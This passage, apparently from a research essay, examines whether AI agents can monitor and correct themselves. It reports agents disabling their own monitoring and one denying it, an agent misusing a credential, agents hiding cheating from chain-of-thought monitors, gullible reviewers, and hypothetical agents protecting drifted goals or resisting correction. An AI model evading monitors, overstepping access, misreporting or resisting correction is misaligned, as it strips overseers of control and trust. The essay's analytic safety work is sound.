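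The monitor reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. Over five months it reviewed tens of millions of sessions and found none in the most serious category. How reassuring this is depends on the catch rate, the share of such cases the monitor detects. If it catches every one, finding none in 20 million sessions puts the true rate below about one in 7 million. If it catches only one in ten, there could have been 30 that it missed. The catch rate may well be lowest for the most serious cases, because an agent pursuing a harmful plan has the most reason to hide it.

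False alarms are a problem at this scale too. Suppose a monitor caught every serious deviation but also flagged 1% of innocent sessions. If one session in 1,600 contained a serious deviation, about the rate OpenAI found for Astra in its replayed coding work, then monitoring 20 million sessions would produce about 12,500 true alarms and 200,000 false ones. Human reviewers would have to check about 17 flagged sessions to find each real problem, and their attention would probably drift, as it did among the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

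A 30-minute delay matters little if an agent has misreported its work, because somebody can correct the report, but it matters a lot if the agent has leaked data or permanently deleted something. According to Tarre, as of March 2026 OpenAI hoped to eventually evaluate risky actions before agents take them.

A monitor also has to watch the right agents. The clean record from March came from ordinary coding work, so it is little evidence about agents in training or evaluation, such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July.

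A copy of a model sometimes notices little, even when it reads the whole record. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read the records of the jobs with secret objectives and rate how suspicious they were. It did very badly at picking out the agents with secret objectives, while simply asking the retrained agents worked almost perfectly. Li and colleagues deliberately chose objectives that are hard for a monitor to spot, which makes questioning look better by comparison. But the result shows that an agent sometimes knows things about its own conduct that another copy can't work out from the record.

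### How much the chain of thought reveals

A monitor can catch more misbehavior when it reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on an agent that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A monitor that saw only the agent's actions caught about 60% of the cheating, while one that could also read its chain of thought caught about 95%. The monitor was GPT-4o, which caught this much despite being a weaker model than the agent. The agent often wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to cheat.

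The researchers then tried penalising the agent in training whenever the monitor found such thoughts. At first this reduced the cheating somewhat. With enough of this training, though, the agent kept cheating but stopped writing about it, which removed the monitor's best evidence. Cundy and Gleave found the same danger with lie detectors. The more developers use a signal to train a model, the less they can rely on it as an independent check.

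*System 2 Alignment* raises the possibility that heavy training could make the written reasoning uninformative even if nobody penalises it. The useful thinking would then happen in the model's internal activity instead of in the text. Herd thinks a fresh copy might still understand private shorthand that a person couldn't, which would be a big advantage. But he adds that without an honest chain of thought, it would be very hard to tell whether monitoring that seemed to work really did.

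GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was still readable enough to be useful in September 2026. AISI could follow how Astra weighed the limits of its task before attacking simulated targets. OpenAI could also read the reasoning well enough to report in its system card how often Astra wrote that it suspected a test. Neither example shows that the written reasoning was complete, so Astra may have had suspicions, or reasons for acting, that it never wrote down.

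OpenAI found the Slack case by reading the record. The monitor could see that Astra had taken a credential and what Astra had used it for, but the monitor graded the replayed conversation only after Astra had finished. In a live session, someone could have cancelled the credential half an hour later, but Astra would already have read the messages.

### Does good self-evaluation now predict good self-evaluation later?

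Developers can combine all of these checks. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog compares this to the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers who can't be sure of building an aligned model would set up many "largely-independent lines of defense" and correct course when one of them shows a problem. Independence is hard to get when the same model does much of the checking.

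Optimists think that present models' ability to evaluate themselves is good evidence about future ones, partly because honesty training seems to generalise well. GPT-4.1 learned to admit mistakes on school questions and then admitted to secret objectives in long tasks with software tools, even when told not to. If honesty carries over that far, it might also carry over to harder tasks and more capable models. The training was also cheap, so developers can easily repeat it for each new model.

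They also argue that judging conduct is a skill. A reader of Herd's metacognition post pointed out that an agent has to work out the right thing to do before it can do it, and that models got better at refusing the right requests when they learned to reason. Herd agreed. A more capable model should find more of its own errors for the same reason it finds more errors in other people's work.

Garriga-Alonso also argues that each new model will be only a little smarter than the last, so an aligned model can supervise the training of its successor, which can then supervise the next one. Developers would never have to rely on a weak model to judge a vastly stronger one. He doesn't regard this as a proof, and admits that the process could be unstable. Small losses at each step could add up. For instance, if each generation kept 99% of the previous one's reliability, about 82% of the original reliability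 would remain after 20 generations.

In each of these experiments, researchers could tell whether the model's account of itself was true, because they had written the secret objective, injected the thought or recognised the cheating, so they could reward honest answers and count dishonest ones. The experiments don't test what happens when people can't check the model's account, which will be more common as models become more capable. When a superhuman system does work that people can't check, they won't know which of its confessions to reward, and they might end up rewarding the ones that sound honest.

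Self-evaluation also improves fastest where the model already agrees with its developers about what counts as a deviation. The optimists' evidence is therefore strongest for slips, such as when an agent uses a credential it shouldn't have and can recognise the mistake when asked. The evidence is much weaker for a system whose standards have gone slightly wrong, since greater skill would only help it meet those standards.

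In 2025 Herd could not guess the odds that these techniques would work on a truly general AI. By February 2026 he leaned towards thinking they can work well up to around the human level and will probably fail soon after. This is a judgement rather than a measured result. He still thinks the techniques would be useful, because systems that stay aligned up to that point could help researchers work out what a lasting solution would need, provided that people use them for this before building anything smarter.

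## Can an AI find faults that it shares?

When a model's work is reviewed by a copy of the model, both have had the same training, so whatever caused a mistake may also cause the copy to miss it. The value of the review therefore depends on how often the two go wrong on the same cases.

Suppose a company has two checks, A and B, and each misses 10% of deviations. The chance that a deviation gets past both is

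*chance that both miss = chance that A misses × chance that B misses something A has missed*

If A and B make independent errors, B misses 10% of what A missed, and 1% of deviations get through. If B misses half of what A missed, 5% get through. If they miss exactly the same cases, the second check adds nothing and 10% get through. The company would measure a 10% miss rate for each check in all three situations, so it couldn't tell from those rates which situation it was in. Expected disasters rise in proportion to the share of deviations that get through, so a company that wrongly assumed independence could underestimate them by a factor of ten.

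### Separately written programs that fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and a vote decides the output. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its wing slats and flaps. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

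Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. After each version passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with a trusted reference program's.

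Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of the tests. But they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. The students hadn't copied from each other, so the problem probably caused the shared mistakes. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked which parts had been hardest.

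Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original claim was fairly narrow. In a passage that the engineer Jack Ganssle quotes on his blog, they reject independence at the 99% confidence level, but only for this particular program.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents, built on several companies' models, produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They should have computed the smallest circle that encloses three points, but instead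 computed the circle that passes through all three, which is far too big when the points lie almost in a line.

Voting still helped: a single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three that voted failed on only 131. But more than half of the 387 comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, and without it the average would be about 173. Although voting is very good at removing a mistake that only one member makes, it did almost nothing about the shared mistake. Nearly a third of the groups still failed, on about 416 inputs each, about as many as a typical faulty program.

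### How far language models' errors coincide

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

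Shared errors weaken review because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer will mark it as right. Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong and the judge would also get 50 of them wrong. If the two would give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 50, the judge approves 30 wrong answers. If the judge picked its wrong answers at random, it would approve about 17. Kim and colleagues found that every judge they tested overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer.

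They also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. This would weaken the hope that better models will check each other better. But some of the similarity could come from mistakes in the answer key, because good models that gave the right answer would all be marked wrong in the same way.

A test of legal knowledge suggests that consulting more models may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

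Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and calculated how much majority voting would improve reliability if the programs failed independently. Groups of three or five programs achieved less than half of that improvement, and groups whose programs all came from one model achieved only about a quarter. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. This is worrying for containment because a missed deviation is most likely to be serious in rare and extreme situations.

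Most of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026. The studies also measured mistakes in answers and code, so two monitors might overlook different misconduct even if they make similar mistakes in law exams. But given these results, anyone who multiplies two monitors' miss rates together should have to show that the misses are independent.

### Going easy on its own work

A model may also judge its own work too kindly. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having ten models rate the same action in two settings. In one, a user presented the action in a fresh conversation. In the other, the action appeared in the conversation as something the model itself had just done. The tasks included fixing software and handling company email.

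In one test, models rated the correctness of software fixes they had written. When they did this in a fresh conversation, a randomly chosen working fix got a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated the fix in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in the same response. The drop happened mainly because the models gave broken fixes higher ratings.

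Some individual ratings changed much more. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. In another setting, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code they had written after following a malicious instruction planted in the files. Letting the models reason at greater length didn't reliably help.

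Telling a model "you wrote this" had very little effect. The bias came from where the work appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had produced the work itself. So developers who test a monitor on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models will tend to overestimate how well it monitors itself.

This problem looks fairly easy to fix. A monitor avoids most of it by reading the record in a fresh conversation, which is roughly how OpenAI's and Anthropic's separate monitors already work. A confession that the model writes at the end of its own task doesn't avoid the problem.

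### What a separate reviewer catches

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that using separate copies as reviewers has helped in his long automated projects. On fairly straightforward work, a reviewer gives him a reasonable picture if he tells it to be critical and not to trust the existing write-ups. Reviewers often tell the worker that it is greatly overselling its results. He also gets better work when a reviewer lists what is missing and a new agent with no history takes over.

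But the reviewers are surprisingly gullible. Workers answer criticism by calling a gap a "documented limitation" or leaving it for future work, and the reviewers often accept this. Some write-ups have convinced reviewers that the worker succeeded, even though Greenblatt had told those reviewers to look for the exact type of cheating that occurred. When workers choose the instructions for their own reviewers, they sometimes tell them to be much gentler.

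A reviewer's score can also be a poor measure of progress, because attempts that cheat accomplish less but look better. A developer who runs ten attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one may therefore be selecting for cheating.

How many faults a reviewer reports depends heavily on what it is asked. Greenblatt had AIs build a set of puzzles that each required several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the result of one of the steps. The AI displayed examples neatly when he asked to see some, without mentioning a problem, but pointed out the flaw immediately when he asked whether there were any issues. Reviewers also catch more cheating when someone tells them which type to look for. This is encouraging for known problems, but nobody can write that instruction for a type of cheating they haven't thought of.

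These are one researcher's impressions, and he expects improvement. He gives about a 70% chance that the problems he describes will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, and about a 45% chance that they will virtually disappear. He thinks similar problems will very likely persist on work that is very hard to check, where human experts often disagree and checking may not be much easier than doing the work.

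### How training can hide errors without any deceit

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) considers what happens when AI agents take over research into the safety of their successors. Each generation of agents would help people estimate whether the next is safe to deploy. The paper argues that this estimate could be catastrophically wrong even if the agents aren't secretly sabotaging the work.

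Their main reason is that training rewards work that people approve of. This improves the work where people can judge it well, but where their judgement is systematically flawed, training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent's research contains 100 errors, and reviewers can see 90 of them. Training removes nine-tenths of the visible errors and none of the others, so 9 visible and 10 invisible errors remain. The total has fallen from 100 to 19, but reviewers can now see only 47% of the remaining errors, down from 90%. They will probably think errors have fallen tenfold, when they have fallen about fivefold.

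The same number of errors slip through in this example, so the filtering alone does no extra harm. Harm comes if people see the cleaner record and trust the agent with more important work, or if training teaches the agent to replace an obvious failure with a convincing one, which Greenblatt suspects has already happened. And if training rewards the agent for passing review by a copy of itself, the errors that survive will be the ones the copy can't detect.

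Bowkis and colleagues add that AI errors may not resemble human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read carefully.

Even correct research can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose people start with even odds that the next model is safe, and each of ten papers, taken alone, would double those odds. If the papers are independent, together they raise the odds to 1,024 to 1. But if all ten depend on the same questionable assumption, they may justify odds of little more than 2 to 1, the same as one paper. A group of agents with the same training could easily make that assumption in all ten papers without anybody noticing.

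Human researchers make shared mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a substance called the aether carried light waves, until experiments and a new theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects itself like this, but they think alignment research lacks safe ways to do it, because an error might be discovered only after people have deployed a dangerous system. Garriga-Alonso expects many tries, but they would answer this concern only if the early failures are small enough to learn from.

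I find the basic mechanism convincing, but nobody has measured how strong it is in safety research. I expect it to be weak for work that a program can test, such as a proof, and strongest for judgements such as whether a good result on an honesty test means that a model is honest. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of today's errors are still relatively easy to catch.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

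In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring during routine work. The company doesn't yet know why, but is considering whether this was "benign overpersistence" or a specific tendency to evade monitoring, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* (2026).

The innocent explanation fits the overeagerness that OpenAI had already found in its coding agents. The agents were doing ordinary jobs and weren't attacking anything. They seem to have interpreted their instructions so broadly that removing the monitoring looked like something they could or should do.

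Some evidence supports the more worrying explanation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that the agents considered whether the monitoring should stay on before they weakened it, so they hadn't overlooked it. One later denied what it had done. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching other software without monitoring.

None of this settles the question. Models also give false accounts of unfinished programming work, so a false denial doesn't show that an agent was trying to escape supervision. The other cases would be more informative if we knew how often agents drop ordinary components that get in their way. OpenAI plans "paired evaluations", which would presumably compare tasks that differ only in whether the inconvenient component is a safety monitor. If agents removed an ordinary component as often as a monitor,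 that would be evidence that they weren't trying to escape supervision. The company also plans to rerun the agents from the same point and examine their internal activations. It appears not to have published any results by 26 October.

Both explanations are bad for self-monitoring, because a copy could share either the misreading or the tendency. OpenAI has responded by giving its automatic reviewer specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to automatically shut down any type of work that lacks an adequate written case for how it is monitored. The shutdown is the more robust of the two measures if ordinary software enforces it, because then it doesn't depend on how a model interprets the rules.

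### Different prompts and different models

Changing a reviewer's prompt is the easiest way to try to make it more independent, but it may have little effect. Nogueira and colleagues asked models to write code in the normal way, to reason step by step first, or to look for an unconventional solution. The choice of prompt made almost no difference to how often the programs failed on the same inputs. A different prompt can still make a reviewer more attentive. A fresh conversation reduces leniency, and Greenblatt's reviewers find more problems when he tells them what to look for. But attention doesn't help a reviewer find errors that follow from its own false beliefs, such as one about circles.

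Using a different model helps more. In the same coding experiment, mixed groups captured 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, compared with 24–27% for groups built from one model. Some pairs of models were much less alike than others. The stronger models also failed in more distinctive ways, which is the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions. A program can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer can, so it isn't clear whether models' errors will become more alike as the models improve.

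Choosing a reviewer from another company doesn't guarantee independence either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that all nine AI judges it tested tended to give higher scores to models similar to themselves. A developer would have to measure how similar two models' errors are before relying on one to check the other.

The poor voting results are also weaker evidence against monitoring than they seem, because a monitoring system can raise an alarm when a single model objects, whereas a majority vote needs most of the models to be right. In the Colombian test, at least one model was right on nearly every question. But acting on a single objection increases false alarms. If 15 monitors each wrongly flagged 1% of innocent actions, independently of one another, about 14% of innocent actions would trigger an alarm. A company could tolerate that rate for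 a few irreversible decisions a day, but not for every command an agent runs.

If a system is superhuman, its developer may have no other equally capable model to check its work. The developer could use a copy of the system, which can follow the work but has the same faults. An older model or a competitor's model has different faults, but it may not be able to follow the work.

### Is an error easier to recognise than to avoid?

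The best reply is that reviewing work is easier than doing it. Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one, and a model that can't avoid an error might still recognise it afterwards. The results from Khullar and colleagues support this. In fresh conversations, models could almost perfectly tell their own working fixes from the broken ones they had been unable to avoid writing, so the same training had produced both the faulty code and the ability to spot it.

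This is good evidence that a copy of a model with the same weights doesn't share all its blind spots. Many errors come from haste, distraction or a bad guess early in a long task, and a fresh copy has a good chance of catching them. The evidence also fits Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors become more scattered as tasks get longer.

The reply works less well when the error comes from a mistaken belief or a wrong standard. A reviewer that thinks the circle through three points is always the smallest one around them will approve a program that makes the same assumption. Ron and colleagues caught the mistake because they had a correct reference program to compare against. A person who programs no better than the agent could also catch it by drawing three points almost in a line.

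No such test exists for much of the work people would want from a superhuman system. A persistent deviation is even harder to catch, because a copy of the system would share it. For example, a copy of the calendar agent would approve any schedule without clashes.

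## Would an AI that mostly follows intent correct its own goals?

Developers can't rely on a copy of an AI to catch a wrong goal it shares with the original, but the AI might still help people find and fix that goal. Garriga-Alonso's optimism depends on a similar idea, that an AI with nearly the right goals will refine them as it gets smarter. Other researchers worry that an AI that examines its own goals could convince itself to abandon good ones.

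### Why small errors might shrink

The best-known argument that a nearly aligned AI will improve comes from Christiano. It concerns corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let people correct it and to help them do so. Jeremy Gillen, Barnett's co-author, quotes the argument in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) before criticising it. It has four steps:

1. An AI has learned roughly what its overseer wants, with some mistakes.
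2. It knows that the overseer would want those mistakes fixed.
3. Because it is trying to do what the overseer wants, it helps to fix them. If it designs a successor, it tries to build one that understands the overseer better.
4. Each repair leaves a smaller error, so the next round starts from a better position.

The argument depends on what the AI is aiming at. Suppose an overseer wants short reports with sources, and the AI has learned to write short reports without them. If its goal is to give the overseer what she wants, it will add sources as soon as she complains, but if its goal is to write short reports without sources, her complaint is an obstacle. Christiano expects that an AI that simply inherits a distorted copy of someone's preferences will keep the distortion or drift further from those preferences.

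In mathematics, a basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system ends up in the same place. If corrigibility has a broad basin, developers only need to get close enough to it for the AI to start helping correct its own goals. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam.

A simple model shows what has to be true for this to work. Suppose each generation of AI removes a share *c* of the remaining error and introduces some new error *d*:

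*next error = (1 − c) × present error + d*

With invented values of 0.5 for *c* and 1 for *d*, an error of 16 falls to 9, then 5.5, then 3.75, and eventually settles at 2. If *c* is zero, the error grows by 1 each generation, however small it starts. So *c* has to stay well above zero, which requires the AI to want its errors fixed and somebody to be able to find them.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, built on Christiano's idea by proposing to make corrigibility an AI's only goal, since any other goal could give it a reason to resist correction. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) describes how such an agent would behave. It would study itself and report ways its designers may have built it badly. If it found a fridge door open by mistake, it would close the door, because leaving it open would cause irreversible damage that its overseer couldn't correct. Harms said in an interview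 with Robert Wiblin that essentially nobody had tested the proposal, so the case for it is still almost entirely theoretical.

### Does the AI want the correction?

One participant in an online debate about Christiano's argument compared a corrigible AI to a space probe that people can reach only by radio. As long as the probe accepts new instructions, engineers can change almost anything about it, even the programming language those instructions are written in. An awkward update makes the next repair harder but still possible. If an update breaks the receiver, however, the engineers can't send a correction because the probe can no longer receive signals.

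The participant thought people could repair most faults in an AI this way. For example, they could politely ask an AI that obeys only polite requests to obey all requests. A critic agreed about most faults but thought one fault of the wrong kind was enough for the approach to fail. Suppose an AI comes to believe it must protect its operator's close friends, and the operator later turns against them. If he tells it to obey him no matter what, it keeps the exception for his friends and lies about having removed it.

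The defender replied that this AI is already outside the basin. A corrigible design should work like file permissions, where the system carries out any properly authorised command and reports any command it won't accept. The critic agreed that the AI was outside the basin, but worried about how it might leave it. Nobody has a formula for corrigibility, so developers train an AI on something else, and it can become less corrigible while its training score improves.

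An older objection is that we should expect any capable agent to resist correction. *Corrigibility and the Frontiers of AI Alignment* (2026) explains that researchers considered corrigibility desirable but "unnatural", because rational agents should want to preserve their current preferences. If this objection is right, an AI will not naturally aim at whatever its overseer wants. The objection applies most strongly to an AI with a fixed goal of its own, such as the one that aims for short reports without sources.

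Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, accepts that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further updates, and proposes a way to remove that reason. The AI would judge each action by the reward it would expect if it could prevent updates without losing any reward, and would consider only the present choice. It would then gain nothing by actually preventing an update. This produced corrigible behaviour in simple grid-based games and in language models that were given the goal in a prompt. Neither test shows that training could give a much more capable system the same goal.

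A defender of the basin argued in the comments on Gillen's post that the right kind of agent isn't conceptually complicated. It would know that its job is to look out for someone whose interests it doesn't fully know, so it would ask questions, learn from corrections and study what people want. As it grew more capable, it would do more of the correcting itself. Gillen replied that such an agent stops being correctable once it has learned enough to trust its own judgement over a person's objections.

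The defender answered that a good reasoner never stops updating, and that about 30 bits of contrary evidence should make it look for an explanation it had missed. Each bit of contrary evidence halves the odds that a belief is true, so 30 bits divide them by about a billion. If an AI put the odds at a billion to one that its overseer would want a project to continue, 30 bits of evidence against this would make the odds about even. But an order to stop might carry much less evidence, since the overseer could be tired or misinformed. If the order carried 10 bits, the odds would still be about a million to one in favor of continuing.

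The defender accepts that a very capable AI would eventually treat people's objections only as evidence, and thinks this is fine if the AI reasons at least as well as people do. Gillen doesn't count this as corrigibility. For containment, he has the better argument. People most need to stop an AI when its judgement has gone wrong, so a stop button offers little protection if it works only after they have persuaded the AI.

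An AI could also conclude on its own that it should accept correction, perhaps because it works among people and needs their trust. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) raises this possibility but leaves open whether reaching that conclusion differs from being aligned in the first place. The paper also notes that even when human authorities successfully accepted limits, as Roman dictators did with their temporary emergency powers, their power tended to expand once the conditions that kept the arrangement stable weakened.

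### Can anyone find the error?

Gillen thinks the basin argument fails even if the AI wants to help, because he doesn't expect people or the AI to find the errors that matter. He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, but must promise it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They can easily fix leaks and drag, but it is hard to work out how the ocean differs from the lake, for example how much stress a storm puts on a rusted bolt.

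By the time an AI has helped to run ten large research projects in a laboratory, it might have redesigned parts of itself, learned a great deal and thought hard about why it does what it does. Developers have to test it before most of this has happened. When they see bad behaviour, the easiest remedy is to train against examples of it. The behaviour goes away, but they can't tell whether they have fixed its cause or just taught the AI to pass the test. Gillen therefore expects the cycle of testing and fixing to stop making progress, because developers lose their evidence of the remaining faults as they remove the ones they can see. In the simple model, *c* falls towards zero while some error remains.

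He doesn't think the AI can fill this gap, because it too can only guess how it will change. A person may never notice a desire because they have never been in a position to act on it. Likewise, an AI could want something that it doesn't consider until it can achieve it, so it could honestly report beforehand that it had found no problem.

Gillen grants that every problem developers fix improves the odds a little, but he still thinks this approach is almost guaranteed to fail. He bases this on repeated attempts to imagine flaws that would pass every available test. He acknowledges that this exercise could make him overestimate the risk, because inventing an unlikely flaw counts as success. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that the basin is broad, but it only weakly supports near certainty that developers will fail.

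Harms has since accepted much of this criticism. He compares the problem to an engine that makes a grinding noise. A mechanic who stops the noise can usually check whether the engine works by running it, but developers may not survive running a dangerous AI to check whether they fixed it. Harms also thinks the picture of a basin leaves out that an AI can be close to perfect corrigibility in how it behaves without being close in how it is built. If no neural network could be perfectly corrigible, for example, the last small improvement in behaviour would require a completely different kind of system.

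Harms also found a serious mistake in his own mathematics. He wanted an AI to maximise a person's power, which he defined roughly as:

*power = value of the outcome when the person's actions follow their values − value of the outcome when their actions follow other values*

He meant the second part as a baseline, but an AI can also increase the difference by making the baseline worse. The full formula's baseline included the ordinary situation, in which people act on their own values, so an AI following it would have had a reason to ruin the world people live in. None of the other researchers who read the proposal seemed to notice this. Harms withdrew the formula, but he still thinks a near miss on corrigibility would be easier to recover from than one on human values.

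A commenter on Gillen's post questioned whether an AI must go straight from guessing about future problems to being controlled by them. The commenter suggested that it might notice something changing and report this while it still wants help. Gillen conceded that this could happen but expected most changes to be sudden. The commenter replied that people often lose their religion in stages, and that a pastor might notice their doubts and try to dispel them. Gillen agreed that this was a decent analogy, with developers as the pastor, and that such attempts can sometimes work.

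Carlsmith's *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests another reply. An AI's motives only need to produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, and reliably refusing to go rogue may be enough for this. Developers can make this standard easier to meet by limiting what the AI may do, but they would still need some idea of which inputs it will encounter.

Herd had hoped for a basin himself, but in a comment on Gillen's post he agreed that "there really isn't much of a basin". He still expects some help from AIs at roughly the human level.

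### Are the overseer's wishes a good guide?

The computer engineer Wei Dai accepts for the sake of argument that an AI might converge on what its overseer wants. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, he points out that the overseer may be wrong about what is good, even by their own deeper standards. They may give too much weight to a fashionable ideology, or prefer advisers who tell them they are right. The overseer and the AI then behave like a single agent with distorted values. Dai argues that for the result to be good, people's values also need a basin of attraction, so that they improve over time.

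This is a problem for Christiano's argument that corrigibility is a safer target than human values. If human values have a broad basin of attraction, an AI that tried to learn them directly could also start with errors and improve. Otherwise, a corrigible AI could help its overseer go further wrong.

One commenter guessed that the basin is thin in some directions and thick in others, and that an AI that started with good methods of reasoning might correct mistakes about particular values, because people find it easier to agree on how to check an argument than on what is right. Another defended corrigibility as a way to avoid locking in the wrong values, since people can change their minds later. Dai replied that a corrigible AI could lock in the wrong values too, if its overseers don't want to hear arguments against their current beliefs.

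Dai's objection goes beyond intent alignment, but it becomes relevant to containment once the AI influences its overseers. Christiano's argument relies on the overseer's wishes to correct the AI when it goes wrong. If the AI persuades its overseer that its mistakes are improvements, the two will agree more often and the AI will look increasingly aligned.

### An agent that asks why it does its job

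Herd worries that an AI could start with good intentions and lose them by thinking carefully. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), he imagines "SuperClaude", a future Anthropic agent that works roughly as well as a smart, focused person and has some long-term memory. It is helpful, harmless and honest, and has no hidden goal.

A user asks SuperClaude to evaluate a product, so it collects reviews and sorts the real ones from the fakes. When it finishes, it asks itself why it was sorting reviews, and remembers that it was trying to judge the product. It asks why it was judging the product, and remembers that the user wanted this. Usually it would then hand over the results. But one day it might also ask why it does what users want, and find no reason beyond the fact that it does.

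Herd argues that questioning its main goal can help an agent achieve it, because an agent that misunderstands a goal is likely to fail at it. The risk is that the agent drops the goal and so doesn't achieve it. Developers train agents to work out what a task is for, and that skill isn't clearly separate from asking what the agent itself is for. It is also reasonable for a language model to ask this, because nobody wrote its goals down precisely.

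To answer it, SuperClaude might imagine situations far from anything in its training, such as how its values would apply if it ran the world. The different principles that could explain its good behaviour in training may disagree about that. Here are some of the conclusions Herd considers, with what each might lead to:

| What the agent concludes | What it might then do |
|---|---|
| Its goal is to follow instructions | Carry on as before |
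| Its goal is to be helpful, harmless and honest in the way its developers meant | Carry on, and ask about unclear cases |
| It has no lasting goals | Carry on, until some task seems to need one |
| Being helpful means acting on whatever text came before | Write its own instructions, without any people |
| Preventing harm matters more than anything else | Force people to be safe |
| Honesty matters more than anything else | Spread the truth even if no one is listening |
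| Letting its present goal change would mean failing at it | Protect that goal from any interruption |
| Goals that a script keeps adding to its reasoning aren't its own | Ignore them |

If SuperClaude saved such a conclusion to its memory as an important discovery about itself, one odd line of thought would become a lasting deviation. It might also decide to protect the conclusion from later changes. Herd compares this to a liquid turning solid, because an agent that used to adopt whatever goal its user suggested would now hold fixed views about its own goals.

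It could be good for an agent to become attached to its goals this way while they are still the right ones. Herd once hoped this would happen by default, but he now thinks an agent that wants to protect its goals would first check what they are, which could start the questioning he fears. When he prompted Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to think about its goals in a single long session, its responses included the idea of stopping its future self from reinterpreting them. This suggests that developers might be able to encourage attachment to the right goals, but one heavily guided conversation can't show whether that would work.

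Herd considers several reasons the questioning might turn out well. Kind people usually keep their kind values after thinking about them, and an AI that behaves kindly may also tend to choose kind goals. But people have brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward that keep working while they reflect, and he thinks language models lack any equivalent. Training also penalises an agent for changing its goal halfway through a task. He expects this to discourage such changes only about as much as training requires, so the agent could still change its goal in a new situation. Training also teaches the agent to pursue many different goals persistently, which would help it pursue a bad one.

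Developers could train a model never to question its main goals. But they would still want it to think clearly about users' goals, and it would have to become an expert on every complex system except itself. Herd doubts the restriction would last. Reviewing a plan before acting on it might delay the problem, but he thinks a capable agent would eventually learn to produce reasoning that satisfied the reviewer.

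Herd's evidence that misalignment is the likely result is thin. He lists goals that could explain a current model's good behaviour and suspects that the intended one isn't more likely than all the others combined, but he calls this count very inexact. Anecdotally, many GPT-4o users in 2025 met a persona, often called Nova, that claimed to be conscious and to want to survive. Much of this was probably role-play, and Nova wasn't specifically reasoning about its goals. Herd thinks that both strong optimists and strong pessimists are overconfident.

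### An early test

The study closest to Herd's scenario came out a year before he described it. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) asked whether the skills an AI needs for long tasks could also make it abandon its alignment. They call an AI's alignment reflectively stable if the AI would keep its goals when given the chance to change them.

An agent on a long task has nested plans. It might be fixing a program that downloads the data it needs for a chart in a report. If somebody sends it a finished chart, it should stop fixing the program. Lucassen and colleagues suggest, as a general rule, that an agent should rethink a level of its plan whenever doing so, with everything it now knows, would change what it is doing.

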